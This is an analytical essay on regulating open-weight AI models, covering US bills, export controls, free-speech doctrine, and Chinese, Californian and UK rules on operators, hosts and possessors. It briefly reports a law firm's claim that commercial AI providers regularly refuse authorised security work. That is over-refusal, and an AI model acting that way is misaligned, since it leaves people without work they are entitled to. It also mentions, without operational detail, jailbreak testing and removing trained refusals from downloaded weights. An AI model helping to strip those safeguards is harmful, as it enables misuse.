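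Senators had already proposed rules for testing open-weight models. The U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) defines deployment to include "releasing an open-source advanced artificial intelligence system". It also counts anyone who "substantially modifies" such a system for commercial use as a developer, so a company that retrained a downloaded model could have to meet the requirements itself. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that developers would have to take part in an Energy Department testing programme before deploying anything, or face penalties of at least $1 million a day. The tests would have to match or exceed the jailbreaks that real attackers might use.

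| Measure | Degree of control | What could stop a release | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Disclosure | Nothing in the law | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Disclosure | Nothing in the law | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary testing | Nothing in the review itself | In operation |
| Anthropic's draft | Testing by self-certified evaluators | A court order | Under revision |
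| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Disclosure for all, assessment for the largest developers | An emergency order from the Commerce Secretary | Trahan has since revised it |
| SAFE AI Act | Testing by the government | A decision of the Commerce Secretary | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Licence | Lack of approval | Introduced in the Senate |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 | Testing by the government | Failure to comply with the programme | Not enacted |

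In September, Senate leaders John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were discussing another bill, which would require companies to design models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The government could block a release, and the company could challenge the decision in court. The senators had not agreed how much power officials should have.

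None of the federal bills is law, and all will lapse on 3 January 2027 if Congress has not passed them. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) found members already preparing for the next Congress. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state rules on disclosure, auditing and incident reports, but neither Trahan's revision nor the SAFE and MONITOR bills would override stronger state laws. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version, so the SAFE AI Act is the only one of these three bills with a Republican sponsor.

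### Export controls

The Commerce Department can already restrict exports of sensitive goods without a new law from Congress. Whether a company needs a licence depends on what it is sending, to which country, to whom and for what use. The same criteria can be applied to a crate of machine tools or to a file that one company sends to another, since export law covers electronic transfers and even the disclosure of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States.

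Export controls do not work for a file on a public website, because the publisher has no specific recipient or destination in mind. Export rules therefore generally exclude technology and software published without restrictions on further distribution. A model's weights can be controlled while they are secret and become exempt once the developer publishes them.

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration applied export controls to model weights for the first time. Its rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions for companies from the United States and close allies. The rule exempted published weights and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, since restricting a closed model would achieve little when a better one was freely available.

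Because of that second exemption, publishing a very strong model would have freed every weaker closed model from control, including those of the publisher's competitors. The rule would have covered less as open-weight models grew stronger. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it.

Export law doesn't cover most closed models either. A foreign customer who uses software on an American server is buying a service, and the Commerce Department has traditionally not counted this as an export of the software, because the program stays where it is. Ordinary export controls on weights therefore apply only to private transfers of secret weights, such as when an American developer sends a copy to a data centre overseas. The controls could be used to punish a thief who took the weights abroad,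 but a company with a valuable model already has good reason to prevent theft.

The government can still act directly on a running service. Its June 2026 order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for customers worldwide, but no order could have switched off downloaded copies.

#### Models coming in

Export controls restrict what leaves the United States, but the best open-weight models mostly come in from abroad. A rule against sending American weights to China doesn't stop an American from downloading K3. According to Masnick (2026) on the website Techdirt, the Trump administration considered banning or limiting open-weight models in July 2026, and much of the AI industry signed an open letter opposing the idea.

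The closest precedent is the Commerce Department's 2024 ban on Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software, under separate powers over technology from foreign adversaries. Kaspersky could no longer sell its products in the United States and, after a few months, could no longer update them. The department did not punish people who kept using their existing copies. This was enough because antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates on new viruses, whereas a language model keeps working without updates. A similar ban would keep K3 out of American companies that follow the law, but private users could ignore it indefinitely.

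Export law contains one exception that a future administration might copy. Since 2020 the Commerce Department has controlled certain files for making guns, even after they are published online, if they are ready to run on a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine. The department could write a similar exception for the weights of very capable models. It would then need to defend the exception against the free-speech objection that litigants have raised over gun files for more than a decade.

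### Whether weights are speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from abridging the freedom of speech. If publishing weights is speech, requiring a licence to publish them is a prior restraint, in which an official decides in advance what people may say. American courts distrust this more than punishment after the fact, because a censor can suppress something before the public can judge it.

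Courts' distrust of blocking publication in advance has limits. In 1979 a federal judge stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Supporters of licensing can cite this decision, but opponents can point out that the government abandoned the case after another publication printed similar information.

Courts also apply different levels of scrutiny to different laws. Under strict scrutiny, which usually applies when the government restricts speech because of its content, the law must be the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. Under intermediate scrutiny, which applies to laws that affect speech for some other reason, the law must serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. A law that restricts no speech needs only a rational basis, which nearly any safety rule has.

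#### The encryption cases

In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. The State Department told him he needed an export licence. He sued, and in 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for him by two votes to one. It reasoned that programmers use source code, the human-readable form of a program, to express ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations. It held that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion and denied applicants prompt access to a court.

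The ruling is a weaker precedent than its reputation suggests. The panel stressed that it was not holding that all software is expressive, and it did not rule on the machine-readable form that computers run. The full court then agreed to rehear the case, which withdrew the panel's opinion, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing took place.

*Junger v. Daley* (2000) has lasted better. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. The government let him export the programs in a printed book but required a licence for the same text in electronic form. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because it is a means of exchanging ideas about programming, but added that courts should take account of what the code can do. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the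 Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted the program's ability to unlock a disc, not any idea it conveyed.

#### The gun-file cases

In 2013 Defense Distributed, a gun-parts company, put the design files for a plastic pistol online. The State Department told the company to take them down until it had permission under weapons export rules. The company complied, but people had already downloaded the files more than 100,000 times, and copies remained available on other websites.

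The company sued, and in 2016 the Fifth Circuit refused to suspend the restriction while the case continued. Two of the three judges thought that the possible permanent harm to national security outweighed a temporary loss of speech, because nobody could undo publication. They did not decide whether the files were speech. The third judge dissented because he considered the restriction a plain prior restraint. The majority's reasoning applies even more strongly to weights, since the government could still allow publication if it lost the case, but winning after the weights were published would achieve nothing.

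The Trump administration settled with the company in 2018 and agreed to allow the files. Several states sued to block the settlement. Responsibility for most such files moved to the Commerce Department in 2020, with the exception for printable files described above.

New Jersey makes it a crime to distribute gun design files to people in the state who lack a gun manufacturer's licence. The Third Circuit rejected Defense Distributed's challenge to the law in February 2026. The court looked at what the particular code does and whether it communicates anything, rather than treating all computer code as speech. A developer that relied on *Junger* to protect its model weights would now have to explain what they communicate.

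#### The case against protection

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who co-wrote *Open-Access AI*, argued in 2024 that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute weights, mainly because people don't communicate with one another through them. A programmer can learn how Bernstein's encryption works by reading his source code, but nobody can learn what Moonshot thinks by reading K3's 2.8 trillion numbers. Weights can produce speech, as a printing press can, without being a message themselves.

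The gun files strengthen this argument. An engineer can at least open the design for a pistol and study the shape of its parts. If courts hesitate to protect that design as speech, they have less reason to protect model weights, which no human wrote.

One reasonable answer is that scientists publish weights so that others can examine them, test claims about them and build on the result, as AI2 does with OLMo. The weights are then part of a scientific exchange much like the one the Sixth Circuit described. This answer works poorly for a company that publishes weights to attract customers to its paid service. The First Amendment may protect some releases and not others, which would be awkward for a licensing office that has to treat applicants alike.

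#### The case for strict scrutiny

A better argument for protection is that people write with language models and read what the models produce. The Supreme Court has held that a special tax on paper and ink can violate the freedom of the press, although paper and ink are not themselves speech. A licence requirement for weights could likewise restrict speech by restricting a tool that people need for it.

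In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) argue that the First Amendment probably does not protect weights as such, but probably does protect the text that people generate with a model as a tool. They would still classify a restriction on releasing an open model as an administrative prior restraint, along with a restriction on access to a closed one. This conclusion is somewhat more credible because Mark and Scher are looking for lawful ways to constrain dangerous AI, and the opposite conclusion would have made their task easier.

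On their view, closed models also have no constitutional advantage over open ones. If the protected activity is using a model to write and learn, an order to switch off Fable 5 interferes with it as much as an order not to publish K3.

Whether strict scrutiny applies would depend on the government's reason for requiring a licence. A licence that depends on what a model can tell users about viruses is hard to describe as content-neutral. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court applied a demanding test to a ban on giving expert advice to terrorist groups, because people broke the law by communicating, but it upheld the ban. The government would argue that restricting instructions for a biological weapon is easier to justify than restricting the peaceful legal training at issue in that case.

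A rule would have a better chance of surviving a free-speech challenge if it were based on something other than information. When the Supreme Court upheld the law forcing the sale of TikTok in January 2025, it applied at most intermediate scrutiny, because Congress was worried about a Chinese company collecting Americans' data, not about the videos. A rule against models that break into computers without being told to would similarly concern what a program does to other people's machines, as the DVD ruling concerned what a program did to a disc.

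#### Chinese developers and American readers

Moonshot could not bring most of these claims itself, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. Americans who want to download K3 do have those rights, including a right to receive information from other countries. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), readers won a challenge to a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad.

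Americans would therefore sue over a ban on downloading Chinese weights. Their claim would be stronger than Moonshot's if the judge regards weights as a tool for reading and writing, but no stronger if the judge agrees with Rozenshtein that a file of numbers conveys nothing. The government would also find it easier to defend barring a business from selling access to K3 than barring a student from studying it.

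#### How a licence could survive

In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that approved films before cinemas could show them, the Supreme Court set the requirements for a lawful system of prior review. The censor must decide within a short fixed time. To block a film, it must go to court and prove its case, and the court must rule promptly. The Supreme Court has since allowed looser procedures for permits that do not depend on content, such as those for large gatherings in a park.

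Anthropic's draft does well against these requirements. The government must go to court and bear the burden of persuading a judge who owes it no deference. Safety advocates dislike the draft largely because of these features, but they are the ones most likely to save it if judges decide that publishing weights is speech. The draft does go further than *Freedman* requires, because it has the court consider the harm of blocking a model without also considering the harm of releasing it.

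The FRONTIER Act instead puts the burden on the developer. The Secretary acts first, and a court generally can't review a provisional order until a final one replaces it. The developer must then sue, and wins only if the order was unlawful or unreasonable. The bill lets developers challenge the constitutionality of the emergency power itself at any time, and they would probably do so when the first order is issued. Congress could reduce the risk by making the government seek a court's approval within a few days of a provisional order. Officials could still act at once in an emergency, and the weights would stay private while the judge considered the evidence.

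A licensing law like the MONITOR Act would also need a firm deadline for each decision, because never answering an application amounts to censorship. If the deadline passes before testers finish with an open-weight model, the law must either let the developer publish weights that nobody can withdraw or let officials prolong the ban. A fair compromise would allow the closed service at the deadline and hold back only the weights until a court has ruled.

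## Rules on those who run, host or possess a model

The American bills put nearly all their duties on the developer. After a developer has published the weights, governments can still regulate companies that run the model for customers, businesses that supply the files and computers, and anyone who keeps a copy. Regulators can supervise a company with customers fairly easily, but they may never learn about someone who runs a model at home.

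### China regulates services to the public

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. They do not apply to companies, universities and other organizations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public, so a bank that runs Kimi K3 only for its own staff is not covered. The measures do not mention people who run a model at home, but those people do not offer it to the public either.

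A provider must sign an agreement with each registered user. If it discovers illegal content, it must stop generating that content, correct the model and report to the authorities. If a user breaks the law, the provider must act against that user, for example by suspending the service, and keep records. Illegal content includes incitement to overturn the socialist system and harm to "the nation's image", so these duties serve censorship as well as safety. They also require an operator that can see requests and close accounts.

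Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the government. In practice this covers most public chatbots, and companies treat filing as a condition of launching. The internet regulator counted 302 completed filings by the end of 2024. Under a 2024 technical document, companies were to show that their model refused at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of acceptable ones. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard on the same subject from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, took effect in November 2025.

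The Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) took effect on 1 September 2025. Providers must put a hidden label in each file's metadata with the provider's name and a reference number for the content. In many cases they must also add a visible or audible label. A user may ask for a copy without the visible label, but the provider must then keep a log for at least six months.

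Output from a model run at home carries no label unless the software adds one. China's labelling rules affect the model's owner only when the owner publishes something. People who post AI-generated content on a Chinese platform must declare it, and the platform must check for hidden labels and mark content it suspects came from AI. No individual may maliciously remove a label or supply tools for doing so. Regulating home users this way takes little enforcement effort, because platforms do most of the checking and nobody has to inspect private computers. The rules don't address harm that never passes through a platform, such as a break-in to a company's network.

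#### Beijing and open weights

Neither set of measures has a rule on publishing weights, and Beijing sent mixed signals in 2026 about adding one. In early July, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported that officials had discussed new limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu AI. *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) cited policy analysts who expected the rules to change. On 17 July, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that China must "encourage open source and openness".

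Some observers took this as a firm commitment to open weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, disagrees, noting that Xi also called for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster thinks the government has not decided how to balance the two aims. He doubts that fear of dissidents running models privately will force a decision, because someone with an uncensored model would still have to reach an audience through Chinese platforms, which verify users' identities and monitor what they post. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are more likely to change officials' minds. If he is right, China can tolerate private models partly because it watches its citizens so closely elsewhere, which makes its tolerance a poor example for democracies.

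On 16 October the commerce ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's export control list. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI, and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws with it. The ministry distinguished between providing services to foreigners and transferring technology to them. A Chinese company would not need an export licence to let foreign customers use a restricted model through a website, app or programming interface. Installing the model on servers abroad would count as an export, though a company using its own overseas cloud could get an automatic permit. Putting a lightweight version on a customer's own device would not count, even though the customer then holds a copy.

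Publishing weights would also qualify for an automatic permit, which the ministry says it would issue almost immediately. Technology already in the public domain would be exempt. As a safety rule this is backwards, because a company can identify a foreign customer who receives a private copy but not everyone who downloads a public one. It makes more sense as industrial policy, since Chinese developers have gained users around the world through open models.

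The ministry also introduced temporary registration before export. By 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed it, according to a state-media account cited in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Registration has not stopped either company, but it gives officials a chance to object. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) concludes that Beijing is allowing the models' release while making clear that it could stop it.

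Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, describes conditions that DeepSeek has since set for itself. Under a policy of 3 December, the company assesses published weights separately from its online service. It will test every model it plans to publish, with the service's safeguards removed, for risks from cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control. A model weaker than the best existing open-weight model in these areas needs only the ordinary checks. An internal committee must approve the publication of any model that matches or beats that one. If a model matches the best closed models, DeepSeek will publish the weights only if the remaining risk is well below its limit.

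The test is less demanding than OpenAI's test of gpt-oss unless DeepSeek also removes the refusals trained into the weights. The standard is also relative, so DeepSeek could publish a more dangerous model with only ordinary checks once a rival had published an even more dangerous one.

### Chatbot laws in California and the UK

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, followed deaths such as Sewell Setzer's. It covers companion chatbots, which can sustain a relationship with a user over many conversations. The duties fall on the operator, meaning whoever makes the chatbot platform available to Californians. Operators must have a procedure for users who mention suicide, including a referral to a crisis service. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be children that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. A person injured by a violation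 can sue for at least $1,000.

Suppose a 15-year-old in San Diego installs Muse Glimmer with free software that gives it a name, a personality and a memory of past conversations. It works like a companion app, but no company runs it, so nobody has to send the reminder or respond to talk of suicide. A court might decide that the software's developer had made a platform available, but the developer still could not know that this user was a child or what the child was typing.

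The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 covers internet services where users encounter content from other users, as well as search engines and pornography sites. In November 2024 the regulator, Ofcom, told chatbot companies that the act applies if users can share their chatbots with one another. It mentioned chatbots that Character.AI users had created to imitate two dead British teenagers. A person who builds such a chatbot at home and talks to it offline is not running an internet service, and no other user encounters it.

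The act was less clear about chatbots that talk to one user at a time, even when a company ran them. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law in April, was partly a response to this. UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026) reports that AI chatbots must now protect users from illegal content such as child abuse images and sexual deepfakes. The new law covers more companies, but a model on a home computer still has no provider to carry out the duty.

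These laws apply whether or not the weights are public. A start-up that downloads K3 and builds a companion app for Californians is an operator, with the same duties as Character.AI. China's measures count access through a programming interface as a service, so a company that sells access to a downloaded model has the same duties as one that trained its own. The measures also apply to individuals, so a student who lets the public use a model running at home becomes a provider.

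The gap therefore appears when users run the model themselves, as under the EU's exemption for personal use. Publishing weights makes this possible, but a rule against all open-weight models would also affect companies that run them under supervision.

### What model hosts can check and remove

Most people who run a model at home get it from a host, which can see the file and the account that uploaded it. From 1 January 2027, the State of California's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025) prohibits hosts from knowingly offering Californians the weights or source code of a generative AI system that does not mark its output as the law requires. Mayer Brown (2025) notes that this applies to free downloads too. The rule sets no minimum size for hosts, so it covers a researcher's personal website as well as Hugging Face.

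The required mark is hidden data identifying the provider, the system and the time of creation. The law requires it only in images, video and audio, so the duty will mostly affect models that generate those. A model that produces only text has nothing to mark, so hosts can presumably continue to offer K3, although the law's definition of a generative system includes text.

Another law, SB 1000, changed the marking rules on 30 September 2026. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that the mark must now be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, where technically feasible. The law no longer applies only to systems with more than a million monthly users. A hobbyist who publishes a modified image generator may therefore have to apply the same marks as a large company and provide a free tool for checking them, though a third party's tool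 is enough.

Marking requirements are hard to enforce on a downloaded model because software outside the weights often adds the marks. The original version of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator from 2022, came with a separate script that added an invisible watermark, which users could turn off by deleting a line of code. A host can check that the files it offers include a working mark, but not whether a user has disabled it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026) quotes the bill's author, who accepted that some marking methods cannot yet withstand deliberate attack.

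The duty covers only hosts that break it knowingly, which matters because Hugging Face has more than two million models and cannot test them all. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 853 (Wicks)* summarised an earlier version of the duty without the word "knowingly". As enacted, the law gives hosts little reason to look for violations, but a host would find it hard to claim ignorance after a credible complaint. The penalty is $5,000 per violation. AB 853 counts each day as a new violation for developers, large platforms and camera makers, but that clause does not mention hosts. Bad publicity would probably harm a host more than the fine.

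SB 1000 also creates a procedure for modified copies. If a developer knows that an identifiable licensee has altered its system so that it no longer complies, the developer has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the licensee. A licensee who gets a notice has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it. In principle this could apply to someone at home who had disabled a watermark, but developers have no duty to monitor their licensees and will rarely know who has downloaded their weights.

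#### What removal achieves

Hosts also remove models under their own rules. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about AI, trained a language model on posts from a notoriously abusive message board and uploaded it to Hugging Face. The site restricted access and then disabled downloads, but people had already downloaded the model more than 1,000 times and copies remained available elsewhere. In 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models designed to depict real people, under pressure from payment companies. Journalists at 404 Media later found that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of these models to Hugging Face.

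The effect of removing a model from a host depends partly on the size of the file. The reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, says published weights are "shared globally in minutes". That is about right for a small model. On a home connection of 100 megabits a second, the 16.8-gigabyte version of Muse Glimmer takes about 22 minutes to download. K3, at 1.56 terabytes, takes about a day and a half, and few volunteers will pay to store and distribute it. A host that removed K3 within hours might prevent many copies, but it would have to learn of the problem almost at once.

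Removal also works better against casual users than determined ones. According to the California committee's analysis, open-source models have made it cheap to create fake nude photographs of real people, and schoolboys have used ready-made websites and apps to do this to classmates. Such sites had over 200 million visits in the first half of 2024. Few of these users would install and adapt a model themselves, so closing the sites and apps would stop many of them, but a professional criminal would use an existing copy of a model.

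### Cloud companies and app stores

Someone who wants to run K3 will usually have to rent the chips. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to report foreigners who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The Biden administration left office without finalising the rule.

The proposal did not cover American customers or people who only ran an existing model. Congress could require checks on anyone who rents enough chips to run a model of K3's size. Like a background check on a gun buyer, these checks would screen customers at the start but not show what they did afterwards. If the police traced an attack to a rented machine, the checks would help them unless the customer had used a stolen identity.

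A cloud company could find out what customers ask their models only by inspecting the machines it rents to them. Hospitals and banks often rent whole machines so that nobody else can read their data. A narrower rule could require the company to act on evidence from outside, such as a complaint from the victim of an attack.

China's labelling measures require app stores, before offering an app, to ask whether it provides generative AI and to examine its labelling arrangements. Similar checks elsewhere would matter most on phones, where many people install software only from Apple's or Google's store. They would matter much less on ordinary computers, because people can download the software for running a model directly from the software's maker.

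### A model as a banned article

The UK has gone further by making it an offence to possess certain models. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* bans making, adapting, possessing or supplying a "thing" made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images, or for helping to create them, with a maximum sentence of five years. Prosecutors need not prove that the owner ever produced an image, so the police could act on the model alone, as they can with a gun held without a certificate.

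The act defines "thing" to include a program, electronic information and a service. A file of weights, an app and a website all count, so a court does not have to decide whether a model is a good or a service. UK nationals can also commit the offence abroad. As of late August 2026, ministers had not brought it into force.

The main limit on the offence is purpose. A general image generator is not illegal to own just because someone could use it to make abuse images. It is clearly illegal to own a model fine-tuned on such images, or a small file of added weights that gives an ordinary model the same ability. The difficult case is a general model whose owner has removed its filter against nudity. The owner might have wanted legal images of adults, so prosecutors would need other evidence of purpose, such as the training images, saved prompts or messages. If the owner has already made abuse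 images with a general model, older laws against making and possessing the images apply.

The offence covers only images. It does not cover a language model that writes abusive stories, but a model adapted to write prompts for making abuse images could count as helping to create them. A person has a defence if they had no reason to suspect what the file was, or if they received it unasked and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. A host is not liable if it did not know what a user had uploaded and removes it promptly on finding out. The police, the intelligence services and Ofcom have defences for their own work. An independent safety researcher would have to show that their purpose was to prevent, detect or investigate crime.

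This approach suits an item with no legitimate use. It would be much harder to apply to a language model that has dangerous knowledge of biology but might also summarise documents and write software. The model's owner could not discover the danger by looking at the file, and might have downloaded it legally before the ban.

American legislators have less freedom to ban possession. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state cannot punish someone merely for having obscene material at home. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), it allowed states to ban private possession of child pornography, largely because of the harm to the children shown. Neither case concerned a tool for making images. A ban on such tools would be easier to defend if, like the British offence, it depended on what they were made for.

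### Finding a private user

A prosecution in Wisconsin shows how the police can find someone who misuses a model at home. In 2024 federal prosecutors accused Steven Anderegg of making thousands of obscene images of children with Stable Diffusion. The authorities learned of him because Instagram reported images he had allegedly sent to a 15-year-old boy. In 2025 a judge, relying on *Stanley*, dismissed the charge of possessing the images at home because they did not show real children, but let the charges of producing and distributing them continue. Prosecutors appealed.

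The police had evidence from a platform that one person had committed a crime, so they did not have to search for people who owned Stable Diffusion. A rule against private users can likewise add a charge against someone the police already suspect. It is much harder to enforce against a person who has broken no other law and shared nothing.

Download records could provide evidence, but for a popular model they would list a huge number of mostly innocent people. They would also miss anyone who had copied the file from a friend. Automatic scanning of private computers would reach more users. In 2021 Apple proposed checking photographs on iPhones against a list of known child abuse images before the photographs were uploaded to its online storage. It abandoned the plan the next year after privacy experts objected that governments could use the same system to look for other material.

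Scanning for models would also be less reliable. Quantisation or fine-tuning would change a model's fingerprint, so the scanner would need to compare the weights more closely or run the model and test its answers. Neither check would show why an owner had removed the model's refusals.

The UK government has chosen a more targeted search power for child sexual abuse images. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* explains that border officers can order a traveller to unlock a device if they reasonably suspect it contains such images. Refusal counts as obstruction. Inland, police can already require suspects to disclose a password in some cases, and refusal carries up to five years in prison if the case involves child indecency.

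Unlocking a phone exposes the messages, photographs and medical records of its owner and of other people. A court may accept this when officers have specific grounds to suspect child abuse, but it would be much harder to justify for an altered chatbot that had harmed nobody. Home users may have described an illness or a legal dispute to a local model because no company would see it. Routine inspection would end that confidentiality, while a careful criminal could avoid detection by keeping the model on a computer that never connects to the internet.

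## The arguments for controlling release, governing use, or dividing duties

Rules on operators and hosts miss most people who run a model privately, and writers on AI policy disagree about how much that matters. Some want governments to test the most capable models before anyone publishes the weights. Others would not restrict publication but would act against people who misuse models, with help from the companies that provide access to the models. A third proposal would give every party, from the developer to the user, duties that match what it controls.

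### Controlling release

Supporters of controlling release argue that some models could help a small group cause mass harm. Publishing a model's weights removes most of the safeguards against this, and nobody can take the weights back. The last chance to prevent the harm is therefore before publication, so they want governments to test the most capable models first and hold back any that prove too dangerous.

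The claim about mass harm is the least certain part of this argument. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* argues that text is not the main obstacle to making a biological or chemical weapon. An attacker also needs practical skill, a laboratory, equipment and materials, and may have to get past suppliers that screen orders. Anthropic fears that a sufficiently capable model could overcome many of these obstacles by helping someone weaponise a dangerous virus quickly with widely available materials. It argues that defence would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped covid vaccines into use.

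Both are predictions about what models can do, and testing could check them. If the Wilson Center is right, most models will pass and their developers can publish them. But the tests would have to measure practical help, because a model can answer exam questions about viruses without being able to guide a beginner through laboratory work.

The Wilson Center also argues that closed models already give much of the same help. This is a claim about marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and tools. Marginal risk is the right thing to measure, but the result depends heavily on the baseline. A closed model may contain as much biological knowledge as an open-weight one, yet its provider's classifiers may stop a criminal from getting the answer. A fair comparison would therefore use the answers that person could get from the closed service.

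The baseline also rises with every release. Suppose five developers each publish a model 10% more dangerous than the last. Each can say that it added little, but the fifth model is about 61% more dangerous than the model that preceded the first. Comparing new models with those available on a fixed date would reveal the cumulative increase. But a rule based only on that comparison would block some models that add no danger because people can already download an equivalent, so a regulator would need to consider both the increase since the fixed date and the increase over current models.

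#### Foreign releases and the cost of testing

Opponents also argue that other countries will publish the weights anyway. Brookings expects people to adopt the best models wherever they come from, and an opinion article in the Washington Examiner warns that if the US restricts its own open models, countries that want control over their AI will build on Chinese ones. Anthropic replies that testing should be global, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons because a pandemic would threaten China too. Until testing is global, an American rule would delay only American releases and lawful American use of foreign models. That would achieve little if a Chinese developer had already published an equally dangerous model, but more if an American developer were about to publish a model nobody else could match.

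The third objection is that testing favours large companies. In *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), the London law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that a well-funded laboratory can absorb the expense more easily than a small open-source team. Anthropic would exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities. The firm considers this the right structure but doesn't want AI laboratories alone to set the threshold.

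The cost of testing a model depends on the test. AISI estimated that one attempt by GLM-5.2 at a simulated network attack cost $46 in computing, so ten attempts would cost less than $500. Imitating a well-funded attacker who retrains the model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, can cost millions of dollars. Governments could pay for the expensive tests, which would answer most of the objection about cost, but small developers would still have to wait for the results.

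### Governing use

The argument for governing use rather than release is that weights cause harm only when someone runs them, and most people who run them do nothing wrong. A ban on publication would deprive all of these people of the model to stop the few who would misuse it, when a rule against misuse would affect only those few. Restricting release would also put the benefits of openness at risk. Small companies can build on a good open model without training their own, and competition between firms that sell access to the same weights keeps prices down. AISI adds that developers can depend on an open-weight model because no provider can change or retire it.

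Lawyers and security firms also have reasons to use open-weight models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya uses them when privileged material can't leave its computers, or when a court or regulator may want a record of exactly how the work was done. It says commercial providers regularly refuse authorised security work, such as reproducing an attack with the system owner's permission.

Stout (2026) argues in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that open models can help with defence. He says a subscription at $200 a month cannot protect billions of devices, but a free local model might check each one for fraudulent emails and suspicious activity. He would still regulate, mainly through the companies that sell access. He thinks these companies are often the "least-cost avoiders", the parties that can prevent harm most cheaply, because they see new accounts, payments and patterns of requests.

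His own example only partly supports this. Anthropic reported that three Chinese laboratories had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which might look ordinary to anyone who couldn't compare the accounts. Only Anthropic had the records to compare them, but the laboratories still obtained the data.

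Stout's economic principle can support controlling release, because the developer of a downloaded model may be the party that can prevent harm most cheaply, and only before it publishes the weights. Supporters of governing use can answer that a private user still encounters other controls. Laboratories that make DNA can screen orders, cloud companies can respond to complaints, potential victims can secure their systems, and the police can prosecute the people they catch. These controls are worth having, and none of them depends on knowing who has the model, but some criminals will get past all of them.

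Punishment is also little use after an irreparable harm. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* nevertheless argues for waiting. It predicts that open weights will eventually become unsustainable, but that smaller disasters will come first. AI would make a biological attack twice as deadly before it made one a thousand times as deadly, and even a small AI-assisted attack would frighten governments into acting. The main weakness of this argument, which the essay acknowledges, is that such attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there may be no small attack before a catastrophic one.

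The weights that made the first attack possible would also stay in circulation after a ban. That may be tolerable for most hacking, because companies can repair their systems and insurers can pay for losses, but it is much riskier for an attack with a biological virus.

### Dividing duties by control

Dries Buytaert, who founded the web-publishing software Drupal, argues that whoever controls a decision about a model should be responsible for it. In *Responsibility follows control*, an essay on the website dri.es, he writes that open weights "unbundle" decisions that one company makes for a closed model. The developer decides how to train and test the model and whether to publish it. A host decides which files to check and what to tell people about their origin. A company that builds a product decides what data the model can read, what it can do without a person's approval and what records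 to keep. Users are responsible for deliberate misuse.

Buytaert once wanted something like drug approval for software, but now prefers the way governments regulate driving, with separate rules for different decisions that might prevent the same crash. Manufacturers must meet safety standards, drivers need licences, and a bar can lose its licence or, in many American states, be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone.

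He would block a model's publication only on clear evidence that publishing it would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model had reached that point, though he thought one eventually would.

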